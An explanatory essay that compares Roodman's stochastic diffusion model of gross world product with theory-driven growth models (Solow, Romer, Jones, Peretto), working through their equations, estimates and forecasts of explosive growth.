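# Trend-Fitting and Theory-Driven Growth Models: Which Kinds of Detail Make a Model More Trustworthy

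## What the two kinds of model are, and what is in dispute

Long-run growth models project the size of the world economy over decades or centuries. They usually measure it by gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. GWP equals world population multiplied by average income, so population growth and rising incomes both increase it. Since 1900 it has grown by about 3% a year.

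Projections of gross world product (GWP) for this century can differ enormously. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single equation with a random component to estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. When extended into the future, the equation predicts that output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman contrasts this with a conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and because countries that have grown fast by catching up with richer ones will slow down as the gap closes.

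Infinite output is impossible, and Roodman does not forecast it. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. Tom Davidson, his colleague at the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), looked at economic causes. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), he asked what process had made growth speed up in the past and whether it still operates. He concluded that a crucial part of it stopped around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. On that view, Roodman's curve should not be trusted by default, although AI able to replace human workers could make growth accelerate again.

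Roodman's equation describes in detail how chance affects history but includes very little about why economies grow. The models Davidson set against it detail the causes of growth and mostly leave out chance. The two men's argument about dates is also about which kind of detail gives better reason to believe a forecast.

### Growth rates and growth patterns

A growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. The rival forecasts differ over how that rate changes as the economy gets bigger, and one equation covers the main possibilities:

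growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is output, s is a constant and B is the scale effect, which is the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to the size of the economy. This means that each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. If B is zero, the growth rate stays the same as the economy grows, and growth is exponential. If B is positive, the growth rate rises as the economy grows, and growth is superexponential. If B is negative, the growth rate falls, and growth is subexponential. The three imaginary economies in the table each start with an output of 1 and a growth rate of 1% a year.

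| Pattern | B | Output reaches 2 | Output reaches 4 | Output reaches 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subexponential | −1 | Year 100 | Year 300 | Year 700 |
| Exponential | 0 | Year 69 | Year 139 | Year 208 |
| Superexponential | 1 | Year 50 | Year 75 | Year 87.5 |

The superexponential economy takes 50 years to double the first time, 25 the next and 12.5 the time after that. However many of these intervals are added together, the total is less than 100 years, so output passes every finite level before year 100. An explosion, in this sense, means that output reaches infinity at a definite date. In this equation, any B above zero eventually produces one. Davidson uses "explosive growth" for something milder, GWP growth above 30% a year. At that pace the economy would double every two to three years, compared with every 20 to 30 years at the pace since 1900, as he explains in a shorter post, *Report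 on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021).

Different stretches of the historical record support different patterns of growth. In the GWP series that Roodman compiled, growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the next about five hundred. But income per person in the United States, the usual proxy for the richest economies, has grown exponentially, at close to 2% a year, for about 150 years. Davidson calls the extrapolations of these two patterns the explosive growth story and the standard story, respectively. Experts who answered the survey he used expected world income per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year to 2100, which fits the standard story.

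### Where growth comes from inside a model

A curve of this kind needs no explanation of why output grows, but economists' growth models provide one. They calculate output from inputs, typically labour, capital (machines and buildings), human capital (skills) and technology. An input is endogenous if the model determines how it changes, and exogenous if the modeller takes its path from outside the model, for example by using United Nations projections of future population. An input is accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is the clearest example, because part of each year's output goes into new machines.

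Roodman works through a small example in a companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). An economy starts with one unit of each of the four inputs and an output of 1. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6. Output then grows ninefold, to 36, because labour, capital and skills have tripled and so has the technology that multiplies their yield. If technology stays at its starting level, output doubles each generation, from 1 to 2 to 4.

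The choice of which inputs to make endogenous can determine the shape of a forecast before anyone looks at data. Robert Solow's textbook growth model converges on steady growth because labour and technology grow at fixed rates set outside the model. When Roodman made every input endogenous, he found that steady positive growth essentially never occurred. In a semi-endogenous growth model, people produce new ideas, but ideas get harder to find, so steady income growth requires growing research effort. Davidson thinks this is the best available explanation of twentieth-century growth. Since population growth is slowing, the model also implies that income growth will slow.

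### Two dimensions of detail

A trend-fitting model takes its forecast mainly from a curve estimated on past values of the series it forecasts. Roodman mentions a nearly pure example, the early COVID-19 model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. Its builders took a hump-shaped curve from Wuhan and Italy, fitted the early part to American data and projected the rest. Critics objected that it contained nothing about how the virus passes from person to person. A theory-driven model takes its forecast mainly from stated causes, so a theory-driven model of an epidemic would start with how the virus spreads. For growth, the causes concern how people, capital and ideas produce output.

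Models of either kind can be crude or elaborate in their stochastic detail and, separately, in their structural detail. Stochastic detail specifies how random shocks arise, accumulate and widen the range of possible outcomes. Structural detail specifies which causes drive the outcome and how they affect each other. Charles Jones's 2001 growth model and Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model both have a great deal of structural detail. They link population, technology and fertility to explain the long stagnation of incomes and the later take-off. The models that central banks estimate for their own economies often have a comparable amount of structural detail and also specify shocks explicitly.

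| Model | Stochastic detail | Structural detail |
|---|---|---|
| Plain exponential extrapolation | Little: one growth rate, perhaps with an error band | Little: no causes |
| Roodman's diffusion | Much: continual shocks that carry through into later growth | Little: GWP is the only variable |
| Jones (2001); Galor and Weil (2000) | Little: chance has at most a minor part | Much: population, technology and fertility interact |
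| Estimated central-bank models | Much: several kinds of shock, with estimated sizes | Much: households, firms and policy interact |

Modelling randomness in detail does not by itself lead to a forecast of fast growth. Davidson reviewed statistical forecasts, based on data since 1900, that also mostly describe randomness and include few causes. They assume that growth fluctuates around a fixed long-run average. Their central figure is about 2% a year with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, which would put explosive growth more than 25 standard deviations from the mean. They differ from Roodman's model in which centuries of data they use and whether they allow the growth rate to trend upwards, and both choices come before any modelling of randomness.

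### A difference of degree

Few working models are purely trend-fitting or purely theory-driven, and it is too simple to call Roodman's mere curve-fitting. He begins with a theoretical economy of several inputs, all of them endogenous, and shows that as such a system nears explosion, each variable comes to roughly follow the one-variable equation given above. He then offers that equation as a practical substitute for the richer model, which the data could never determine. On this reading, his estimate of B gives some information about how strongly the hidden inputs reinforce one another overall, but not about what each input does.

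Roodman had much less theory to guide him in modeling the randomness. He chose the form of the shocks because it keeps the mathematics solvable, so a model's precise probabilities can depend on a choice made for convenience. He warns that this restriction may lead the model to misestimate how much chance there was in economic history.

Theory-driven models also draw on past data. Jones set a central number in his model, the one governing how existing knowledge affects the discovery of more, by trying several values and keeping the one that seemed to fit best. The growth models behind many standard projections to 2100 rely on past data even more. They include inputs, investment and a production function, but most assume that technology will keep improving at a constant rate close to its recent historical average, and that assumption drives the long-run results. Davidson found that these models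 provide no support for the assumption beyond what the raw data already give. They are theory-driven in form, but as forecasts of long-run growth they are closer to trend-fitting models.

### What the forecast is for

How much trust a model deserves may depend on what it is used for. For the near future, Davidson would put more weight on the steady growth of the last century or so, because the data are recent and of higher quality. The further ahead the forecast, the more weight he would give the 10,000-year series, because it covers a longer span and includes large changes in the growth rate.

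If conditions change so that more output no longer leads to more people, a curve fitted to millennia in which it did may mislead. A forecaster can remove that link from a model with population as a separate input and see the effect, but cannot do this with a model whose only variable is GWP. This is the best argument for structural detail, but it depends on the model's causal account being right. Davidson concedes that good evidence for or against particular growth models is hard to get and that empirical tests often conflict.

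Growth models are also meant to explain growth, and a model that does this well may not predict well. Solow's model does not explain technical progress, but it might still predict the next ten years well enough. Another model might explain the industrial revolution and be of little use for predicting the 2030s.

### Shocks, parameters and the form of the model

Random shocks such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions would make outcomes vary even if a model were exactly right. Roodman ran his fitted equation twenty times from the same starting point in 10,000 BCE. One simulated world exploded by 3000 BCE, and others still had not by 5000 CE.

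Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values of a model's parameters, assuming the model's form is right. It comes partly from errors in the historical data. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, and he allowed for this imprecision by using slightly different parameters in each of 10,000 further simulations. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the form itself is right. Roodman states in a note that his simulated ranges leave out model uncertainty.

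That omission may matter more than everything the ranges include. Under Roodman's equation, starting from the 2019 level of output, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. Davidson built a variant, the growth multiplier model, that keeps the tendency of growth to speed up as output rises but starts from the actual recent growth rate and gives older data less weight. His preferred version left a 15% chance that no explosion ever comes. Although both models draw on the same history, his put the median date for explosive growth at 2093, 50 years later than Roodman's median of 2043 (80% range 2034 to 2065). Davidson considers his own variant too conservative and Roodman's predictions too aggressive.

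The theory-driven projections that Davidson reviewed give a single figure for each year. Their makers usually represent uncertainty by running several scenarios with different input assumptions, which shows how much the results depend on those assumptions but not how likely the assumptions are. A single line from a growth model can therefore look more certain than Roodman's wide band simply because nobody has calculated a band for it.

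## A growth model with detailed randomness: Roodman's diffusion

Roodman dated his paper 15 June 2020 but posted it to the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026. Its data end in 2019, so the later posting adds no new evidence. The model has one variable, GWP, and four parameters: the scale effect B, a rate of investment, a rate of depreciation and the size of the random shocks. It is a diffusion, meaning that the variable drifts in a direction that depends on its current value while small random shocks continuously disturb its path.

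### The equation without shocks

With Y standing for GWP, the growth equation is: growth rate = s × Y^B. Multiplying both sides by Y gives the amount by which GWP rises in a year, s × Y^(1+B). If GWP starts at Y₀, then after t years it equals

Y = (Y₀^(−B) − s × B × t)^(−1/B)

When B is above zero, the quantity in brackets falls by the same amount every year. Because it carries a negative power, Y becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. The wait is

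Y₀^(−B) / (s × B) years, which equals 1 / (B × current growth rate)

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to two thousand years of world population. They predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They preferred the equation to exponential growth because, under exponential growth, two halves of a population grow just as fast apart as together, so it makes no difference whether their members ever meet. With B above zero, the halves grow faster together, as one would expect if people copy each other's inventions.

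B determines how much the economy must expand before its growth rate doubles. Y^B has to double, so Y has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/B), which is about 3.5 for B = 0.55. The table applies this to Roodman's preferred estimates, starting from his figure for GWP in 2019.

| GWP (trillions of 1990 dollars) | Growth rate under the equation | Years left until explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 7% | 25 |
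| 258 | 14% | 13 |
| 907 | 29% | 6 |
| 3,180 | 57% | 3 |

Each 3.5-fold rise takes half of the remaining time, which puts the explosion in about 2044. But the table's first row overstates present growth at 7%, while in Roodman's own data GWP grew by 2.9% in 2019. The equation calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy alone, so decades of slower growth do not lower the rate it starts from. Using 2.9% in the formula for the wait moves the explosion to about 2081. Davidson's variant starts from the actual growth rate, which is why it gives a much later date.

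### Depreciation and continuous shocks

Roodman then adds a depreciation rate, δ, so that the growth rate becomes s × Y^B + δ. A negative δ means the economy loses a fixed fraction of its productive capacity each year. This creates a threshold size below which the economy shrinks, because losses outweigh reinvestment, and above which it grows and eventually explodes. In the preferred fit, the loss is about 0.003% a year. Roodman thinks this rate is implausibly low for machines or skills but could make sense if ideas are the stock that matters over millennia.

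The last ingredient is chance. The full equation for the change in GWP over an instant dt is

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first part is the drift. In the second, dW is a random step, and σ sets the size of the shocks. The steps are independent, so their variance adds up over time, and their combined standard deviation over a century is ten times what it is over a year. A shock also has a lasting effect because it changes Y, which determines later growth. A lucky invention brings the next one forward, and a plague delays later growth. Most probability distributions for future GWP therefore have a long upper tail.

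Dividing the square-root shock term by Y shows that shocks to the growth rate have a standard deviation of σ × Y^(B/2), which rises as the economy grows. At the fitted values, the standard deviation over one year is about half a percentage point in 10,000 BCE and about ten percentage points in 2019. Recent growth has varied much less. In Roodman's series, annual growth stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% from 1951 to 2019. His preferred fit uses only one observation per decade after 1950, but growth per decade was also steady, at between 35% and 64%.

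Evidence on individual countries also points the other way. *Universal features in the growth dynamics of complex organizations*, a study of 152 countries between 1950 and 1992, found that annual growth rates vary less in larger economies. Their spread is proportional to GDP raised to the power of about −0.15, so a country with twice the GDP has a spread about 10% narrower. In the diffusion, doubling GWP makes the spread about 21% wider. The comparison is imperfect because the diffusion describes one world economy at different dates, while a big country may be steadier than a small one in the same year just because it has more industries, whose gains and losses offset each other. Still, this evidence gives no independent support to the assumption that shocks grow with the economy, which Roodman made for mathematical convenience.

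### The substitution that makes the model solvable

Most equations that combine accelerating growth with continuous shocks have no exact solution. Roodman avoids this problem by tracking X = Y^(−B), which falls as GWP rises and reaches zero when GWP reaches infinity. At the preferred value of B, X was about 0.77 in 10,000 BCE and 0.002 in 2019.

Without shocks or depreciation, X falls by a constant s × B a year while growth in Y accelerates. Shocks slow the average fall in X because the graph of Y^(−B) is curved, so equal rises and falls in Y do not have equal and opposite effects on X. The size of this effect can be calculated with a rule from stochastic calculus, which Kiyosi Itô developed for random processes. At the fitted values, shocks slow the average fall by about 11%, which moves the date at which X reaches zero from about 2044 to about 2047, the median in Roodman's results.

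The equation for X has the form

dX = (b × X + c) dt + √(2a × X) dW

where a, b and c are combinations of the original four parameters. William Feller solved this equation in 1951, and in finance it is the Cox-Ingersoll-Ross model. Financial economists restrict b to be negative and c positive, which keeps pulling X back towards a positive level. The GWP estimates have the opposite signs, so once X is small it drifts towards zero. The random part contains √X only because the shocks to GWP had the particular form that Roodman gave them. Any other form, such as shocks to growth that keep the same size at every level of GWP, would have produced an equation to which Feller's solution does not apply.

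The solution also requires an assumption about what happens when X reaches zero, where GWP is infinite. X may bounce back, making GWP finite again at once, or stay at zero, leaving GWP infinite. Roodman fitted both versions and reported the one that matched the data better. In all four of his samples, that was the version in which GWP stays infinite.

Feller's solution gives the exact probability distribution of X at any later date, given its value now, and converting X back to Y gives the distribution of GWP. The estimation then works as follows:

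1. Choose trial values for the four parameters.
2. For each pair of neighbouring observations, use the formula to calculate how probable the later GWP figure was, given the earlier one and the number of years between them.
3. Combine these probabilities into a single score for the whole series, the likelihood.
4. Adjust the parameters until the likelihood is as high as possible.

The preferred sample has 36 GWP figures and so 35 steps. The first step spans 5,000 years and the last spans nine, but the same formula covers both. Roodman gave the older figures less weight because they are less certain.

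### What the diffusion repairs in Kremer's estimate

The economist Michael Kremer had already estimated an accelerating growth equation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), using population figures that go back a million years. He predicted the growth rate between each observation and the next from the population at the start, and chose the parameters by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared prediction errors. Roodman objects that this method takes a growth equation with no randomness and attaches an independent error to each observation, regardless of how many years have passed since the last one.

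Suppose that the method is right about growth over five years. An exaggerated example shows what this implies for ten. An economy of size 1 grows by 50% in its first five years, and its growth rate is proportional to its size, so it then grows by 75% and reaches 2.63. Now let a shock in the first period change growth by 20 percentage points in either direction:

| Shock in the first five years | Size after five years | Growth in the next five years | Size after ten years |
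|---|---|---|---|
| −20 points | 1.3 | 65% | 2.15 |
| None | 1.5 | 75% | 2.63 |
| +20 points | 1.7 | 85% | 3.15 |

The good shock adds 0.52 to the final size and the bad one subtracts 0.48. Both effects are much bigger than the original shock, because the shock changed the growth rate in the second period as well as the size of the economy. The correct ten-year model therefore has lopsided errors whose spread depends on the economy's starting size. But least squares assumes the same kind of simple error whether observations are five or ten years apart, and that cannot be true of both intervals. Roodman suspects that this makes extreme outcomes look rarer than they are.

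In the diffusion, shocks arrive at every instant, and the probabilities for five years, ten years or a millennium all come from the same process. Running the model for five years twice gives exactly the same probabilities as running it once for ten.

To compare his method with Kremer's least squares, Roodman simulated histories from his own fitted model, in which the true B was 0.552, and estimated B both ways. The estimates from the diffusion had a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.136 for least squares. Least squares was too high by only 0.019 on average, and the diffusion was almost exactly right. As Roodman says, theory guarantees that his method will do better when the data come from his own model. The useful result is the size of the gain, which is almost entirely in precision. An estimate of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.136 would still be four standard errors above zero, so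 Kremer's simpler method could also have detected acceleration of this strength.

Kremer's and Roodman's estimates for population differ by much more than that bias. Kremer's were 1.03 and 1.22, depending on the specification, and Roodman's is 0.56. Their data end at different dates, and Roodman's include more of the worldwide fall in fertility. If Roodman's simulations are reliable, the treatment of errors explains little of the gap. Correcting Kremer's inconsistent error term matters more for the spread of possible futures, which the original term could not have described properly.

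### Estimates from four samples

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series, two starting in 1 million BCE and two in 10,000 BCE. For each starting date, one version uses every annual figure after 1950 and the other uses only one per decade, plus 2019. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Start of data | Data after 1950 | B | Median explosion year, starting from 2019 | Chance of never exploding, starting from the first observation |
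|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 (9) | 98% |
| 1 million BCE | Ten-yearly | 0.630 (0.041) | 2041 (7) | 61% |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 (14) | 15% |
| 10,000 BCE (preferred) | Ten-yearly | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8) | About 1 in 6 billion |

All four estimates of B are many standard errors above zero. Roodman also tested a version without the accelerating term, in which growth varies around one constant rate, and rejected it decisively in every sample. That test rules out a single exponential trend for all of history, but not a switch to exponential growth in the last century or two.

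Using annual data lowers B and delays the explosion by about two decades or more. Roodman attributes this to the model's lack of memory. The model predicts future GWP from its current level alone, but in annual data an unusually good year may precede a weaker one as the economy returns to trend. Such reversals occur only in the modern part of the series, where GWP is highest, so they make growth seem less responsive to size than it is in the long run. Using figures ten years apart avoids most of this problem.

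The choice of starting date most affects the early odds. In the longest annual sample, the economy of 1 million BCE begins with a GWP of about $50 million, below the estimated threshold of $77 million, so without luck it would have shrunk away. The chance of failure is 98%, and only one of the 99 histories Roodman simulated from this point took off. In the ten-yearly version, the threshold is $45 million, just below the starting value, and the chance of failure drops to 61%. A small difference in a very uncertain number therefore changes how likely civilisation is in the model. Roodman offers two explanations for the 98% figure. Humanity may have been lucky, since only lucky worlds contain people who can ask the question, or the model may be badly incomplete, which he says it surely is.

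Roodman mildly prefers the last sample, which starts in 10,000 BCE, because it avoids assuming that the same parameters applied before and after language developed 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, when ideas began to spread more freely. This is sensible, but it is a judgement. The median date varies by up to 32 years across the four samples, and the preferred sample's standard error of 8 years doesn't include any of that variation.

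The standard error describes how precisely the data determine the median explosion date, not how much luck could shift the actual date. With the parameters fixed at their preferred values, so that only future shocks vary, Roodman's formula puts 80% of explosion dates between about 2040 and 2055.

The preferred fit's chance of about 1 in 10^69 that the economy never explodes is largely a result of the model's threshold, not overwhelming evidence for an explosion. In this model, the economy avoids an explosion only if it becomes so small that depreciation outweighs growth. That happens below a GWP of about $69 million, which would support roughly 170,000 people at the $400 a year that Roodman takes as subsistence. GWP would have to fall about a millionfold to reach this threshold. If depreciation were exactly zero, there would be no threshold and the probability would be zero, and the estimate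 of depreciation is well within one standard error of zero. So even if the model leaves out nothing important, the data barely constrain how small the probability is.

### What one variable keeps and what it loses

The multi-input economy behind the equation has the same four inputs as Roodman's worked example (technology, capital, labour and skills), plus depreciation and a fixed stock of natural resources. The level of technology can make reinvestment in any of these four inputs more or less productive. The one-variable equation keeps reinvestment, depreciation and the overall feedback from size to growth.

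The link to B comes from a table of numbers, a matrix, that records how strongly the growth of each input responds to the level of every other. As the economy nears an explosion, one combination of inputs outgrows the rest. A single number, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, determines how fast that combination accelerates. Roodman interprets B as this number divided by the returns to scale of all the inputs together. When capital, labour and the other conventional inputs jointly have constant returns, and technology has no net effect on reinvestment in them, he can work back from B to the returns on research:

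returns parameter for technology ≈ 2B − 1 / (2B)

A value of zero means that existing technology neither helps nor hinders the search for more, and a negative value means that ideas get harder to find. The preferred B gives 0.20, with a standard error of 0.18, and Roodman concludes that returns to research have been roughly constant over the long run. But when he applied an adapted version of the method Nicholas Bloom and colleagues use to study research productivity to American data for 1930 to 2015, he got about −3.

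Putting −3 into the same formula gives a B of only 0.15. The growth rate would then double after a nearly hundredfold rise in GWP instead of a 3.5-fold one. Starting from growth of 2.9%, an explosion would be more than two centuries away, but it would still come, because every input in this economy responds to output and even poor returns to research leave B above zero. So the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find weakens the case for an explosion this century much more than the case for acceleration in general. A single B estimated over twelve thousand years cannot show whether returns have changed recently.

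The equation also doesn't distinguish population growth from growth in income per person. For most of history, income per person had little trend, because extra output supported a larger population. A model needs at least two variables that affect each other to explain this. Roodman warns that a one-variable model may be unable to reproduce both the long stagnation and the sudden take-off.

His attempts to fit the equation to other series support this. The equation suits GWP best because people reinvest output. Income per person is a ratio and isn't itself reinvested. When fitted to world income per person since 10,000 BCE, the model gives a B of 1.7 and a median explosion date before 6600 BCE.

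The dates that start from 2019 also disagree with each other:

| Series | B | Median explosion year, starting from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| World income per person | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 (5) |
| GWP | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) |
| World population | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 (48) |

In the theory behind the equation, when one variable explodes, each of the others either explodes at the same moment or collapses. GWP is population multiplied by income per person, so separate explosion dates for the three are hard to reconcile with the theory. Roodman attributes the late date for population to the fall in fertility.

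The one-variable equation also leaves out natural resources. In one simulation of the multi-input economy, Roodman let resources renew slowly while production used them up. The renewal brought the take-off forward by about a thousand years, but the growing economy then exhausted its resources and output fell to almost nothing. The one-variable equation has no such turning point, because in it a larger economy always tends to grow faster. Roodman also notes that both versions hold investment behaviour fixed, although people facing rapid change would presumably adjust. In his companion essay, he adds that inventions take time to spread, and that such delays would prevent output from becoming infinite, though it could still become enormous.

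Roodman ran the multi-input economy twice without shocks, changing only the starting levels of technology, capital and skills. The economy decayed when each started at 0.03107, but exploded around the year 1800 when each started at 0.03117. No historian could measure the Stone Age economy to within a third of a percent, so the timing of a take-off would be unpredictable in practice even if chance had no part in it. Roodman argues for a random one-variable model partly because it can imitate this behaviour and is still simple enough to fit. The estimated shocks therefore include the effects of causes that the equation omits, as well as chance events such as plagues and lucky inventions, and the GWP series alone is not enough to separate the two.

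## Growth models built on explicit economic theory

We need a theory of how the economy works to tell the causes of growth apart from luck. The main theory-driven models share much of their algebra but differ in their assumptions about what makes technology improve and what makes population grow. These two assumptions largely determine whether a model forecasts steady, slowing or explosive growth.

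### Technology from outside the model

Most of these models descend from one published in 1956. Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, assumed that people save a fixed fraction s of output and turn it into capital, while the labour force grows at a fixed rate n. His central equation tracks capital per worker, written here as k:

yearly change in k = s × f(k) − n × k

Here f(k) is output per worker. The first term is new capital, and the second is the capital needed to equip new workers. Each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before, so the first term flattens as k rises, while the second rises in a straight line. If k starts low, investment more than equips the new workers, and k rises until the two terms are equal. If it starts above that level, it falls back to it.

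At that point output grows at the rate n, and output per worker stops growing. More saving does not change this. If a 1% increase in capital raises output by a third of 1%, doubling the saving rate eventually makes workers about 41% more productive, and then their productivity levels off. Income per person can keep rising only if technology keeps improving. If technology makes each worker g% more productive every year, income per person also grows at g% in the long run, so the modeller's choice of g sets the long-run growth forecast.

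The result also depends on constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Solow noted that this assumption rules out scarce land. He chose a fixed rate of population growth, but mentioned an older approach that holds wages at subsistence and lets the number of workers adjust. Models of the distant past went back to that approach.

### Ideas that many people can use at once

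*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) explains technological change within the growth model. It treats technology as a set of instructions for combining raw materials. For example, people used iron oxide as a pigment a century earlier, but by 1990 they were also coating plastic tape with it to record video. Private firms develop many such instructions because they expect to profit, so the pace of improvement depends on economic decisions.

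Instructions are also non-rival, which means that one person's use of them leaves just as much for everyone else. Any number of factories can use the same design at once, whereas a worker's ability to add is rival because the worker can't be in two places at once.

Non-rival ideas lead to increasing returns. In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive and makes 100,000 of them a year with one factory and 100 workers. A second identical factory doubles output without any new design work. If the firm had spent 20,000 hours on the design, it could have made a 30-megabyte drive with the same equipment. Doubling every input, including design time, would triple the total storage it produces each year.

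Davidson gives a simplified version of the equation for new ideas in this family of models:

growth rate of A = c × R

A is the level of technology, R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. A fixed number of researchers produces steady growth forever, and doubling that number doubles the growth rate. Romer measured scale by human capital rather than headcount, so in his model a large population does not guarantee growth.

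The forecast depends on existing knowledge helping researchers by exactly the right amount to keep the percentage gains steady. It also conflicts with the modern record. Davidson points out that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years while income per person has grown at a constant rate. Under this equation, income growth should have sped up.

### Ideas that get harder to find

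Charles Jones removed this conflict in 1995 by letting each percentage improvement require more work than the last. Leaving aside the chance that researchers duplicate each other's efforts, his equation is:

growth rate of A = c × R / A^β

This equation reduces to the previous one if β is zero, but a positive β means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is 3.1 for the American economy as a whole, so each doubling of technology multiplies the research needed for the next 1% gain by almost nine.

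For technology to grow steadily, R has to rise as fast as A^β, which gives a simple rule:

growth in technology = growth in research effort / β

With β at 3.1, technology grows by about 1.3% a year if research effort grows by 4% a year, and by about 0.3% if effort grows by only 1%. Income grows somewhat faster than technology because better technology also leads to more capital. If capital receives a third of income, income per person grows by about 1.9% a year in the first case, which is close to the historical US rate, and by about 0.5% in the second.

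But growth takes a long time to reach its eventual rate of 0.3%. The table applies the full equation to an economy whose technology has been growing at 1.29% a year and whose research effort then changes pace.

| Years after the change | Effort still grows 4% a year | Effort grows 1% a year | Effort stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29% | 1.29% | 1.29% |
| 25 | 1.29% | 0.78% | 0.65% |
| 50 | 1.29% | 0.59% | 0.43% |
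| 100 | 1.29% | 0.45% | 0.26% |
| Eventually | 1.29% | 0.32% | 0% |

Even if research effort stops growing entirely, technology growth takes 25 years to halve. A forecaster who used only the simple rule would expect the slowdown much too soon.

Semi-endogenous models like this one usually take population growth as an input, so their forecasts depend on how many people there will be and what share of them will do research. Roodman notes that even the United Nations' high projection has population growth slowing from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. The share of people in research can't rise for ever either. Davidson cites an estimate by John Fernald and Jones that the rising research share accounts for 58% of growth since 1950, and better education for another 20%. He also cites a projection from a model of this type in which income per person grows by an average of only 0.45% a year to 2100, even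 before allowing for slower population growth.

The value of β is much less certain than a figure like 3.1 suggests. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Roodman adapted their method to divide by consumer prices instead, which is equivalent to a β of 4.0. Jones chose a value equivalent to 0.5 for a later model that covers thousands of years. With a β of 0.5, technology would grow by 2% a year if research effort grew by 1% a year. The direction of the forecast is more certain than its size, because any positive β implies that growth will slow if research effort grows more slowly.

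### The knife-edge problem

A constant number of researchers produces constant growth only if β is exactly zero. The table shows what happens at other values of β, starting from technology growth of 2% a year.

| β | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% | Falls towards zero |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.4% | Falls towards zero |
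| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | Stays at 2% |
| −0.1 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 3.3% | Infinite output in year 500 |
| −0.5 | 4.0% | Infinite output | – | – |

Economists call a requirement like this a knife-edge condition. The value of β reflects two unrelated effects. Researchers may use up the easy discoveries, which raises β, and they may use existing technology to work more effectively, which lowers it. Davidson sees no reason for these effects to cancel exactly.

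Other explanations of steady growth share the weakness of needing exact parameter values. In some models, growth comes from accumulating capital, and doubling capital per worker has to exactly double each worker's output. Solow later said that expecting such luck required a belief in the tooth fairy. In another group of models, research spreads across a growing number of products, so a larger population doesn't speed up growth. These models need two exact values, one for how knowledge builds on itself and one for how the number of products rises with population.

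Solow wrote his 1956 article to remove a knife-edge from the earlier growth model of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar. In their model, firms could not substitute capital for labour, so the slightest mismatch between saving and population growth led to rising unemployment or prolonged inflation. Solow removed the problem by allowing substitution. He also argued that an assumption needs to be reasonably realistic when a conclusion depends sensitively on it, and the assumption that β is exactly zero does badly by this standard.

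Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of growth models need some condition of this kind to produce constant growth. Davidson thinks the proof shows that the problem is hard to avoid, not that every such condition is unreasonable, and Growiec agreed in private discussions. Constant returns to capital, labour and land together are also an exact condition, but there is a good argument for them, since an identical second factory on identical land should produce as much as the first.

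The exact condition in Jones's 1995 model is that population grows exponentially. Jones defended it on the biological grounds that people reproduce in proportion to their number. The condition roughly held in the twentieth century, and the model does not need β to take any particular value. Largely for this reason, Davidson is about 75% confident that population growth is the ultimate explanation for the recent steady rise in incomes.

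The knife-edge argument is weaker over a single century than over the very long run. After 100 years, growth is 1.7% if β is 0.1 and 2.5% if β is −0.1, and either would be hard to tell apart from constant growth in real data. So the argument counts against any claim that growth must stay constant forever, but it does not rule out growth of roughly 2% until 2100. The better evidence against a β close to zero is that research effort has increased greatly without any increase in growth.

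### A possible escape through competition

Pietro Peretto's *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020) offers a way to model constant growth without choosing an exact value for the strength of increasing returns. Its economy contains many firms, each of which invests in improving its own technology, with increasing returns. If the number of firms were fixed and a constant share of output went into improvement, output would become infinite in finite time. But people can also invest in starting new firms. Each new firm leaves less research money for the others, which slows improvement at every firm. In the model, people seeking profit start firms at just the rate that keeps growth constant.

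Davidson studied Peretto's model closely and suspects that it has a knife-edge after all, in the fixed cost that a firm pays to operate. Peretto makes this cost proportional to the firm's level of technology. He confirmed to Davidson that growth would not be exponential if the cost rose with technology to the power of 0.9 instead of 1, and he thought the same was probably true of 1.1. Nobody has fully worked through the mathematics. But an exponent of 1 may be the natural choice, because with any other value fixed costs might eventually shrink to nothing or take up the whole budget.

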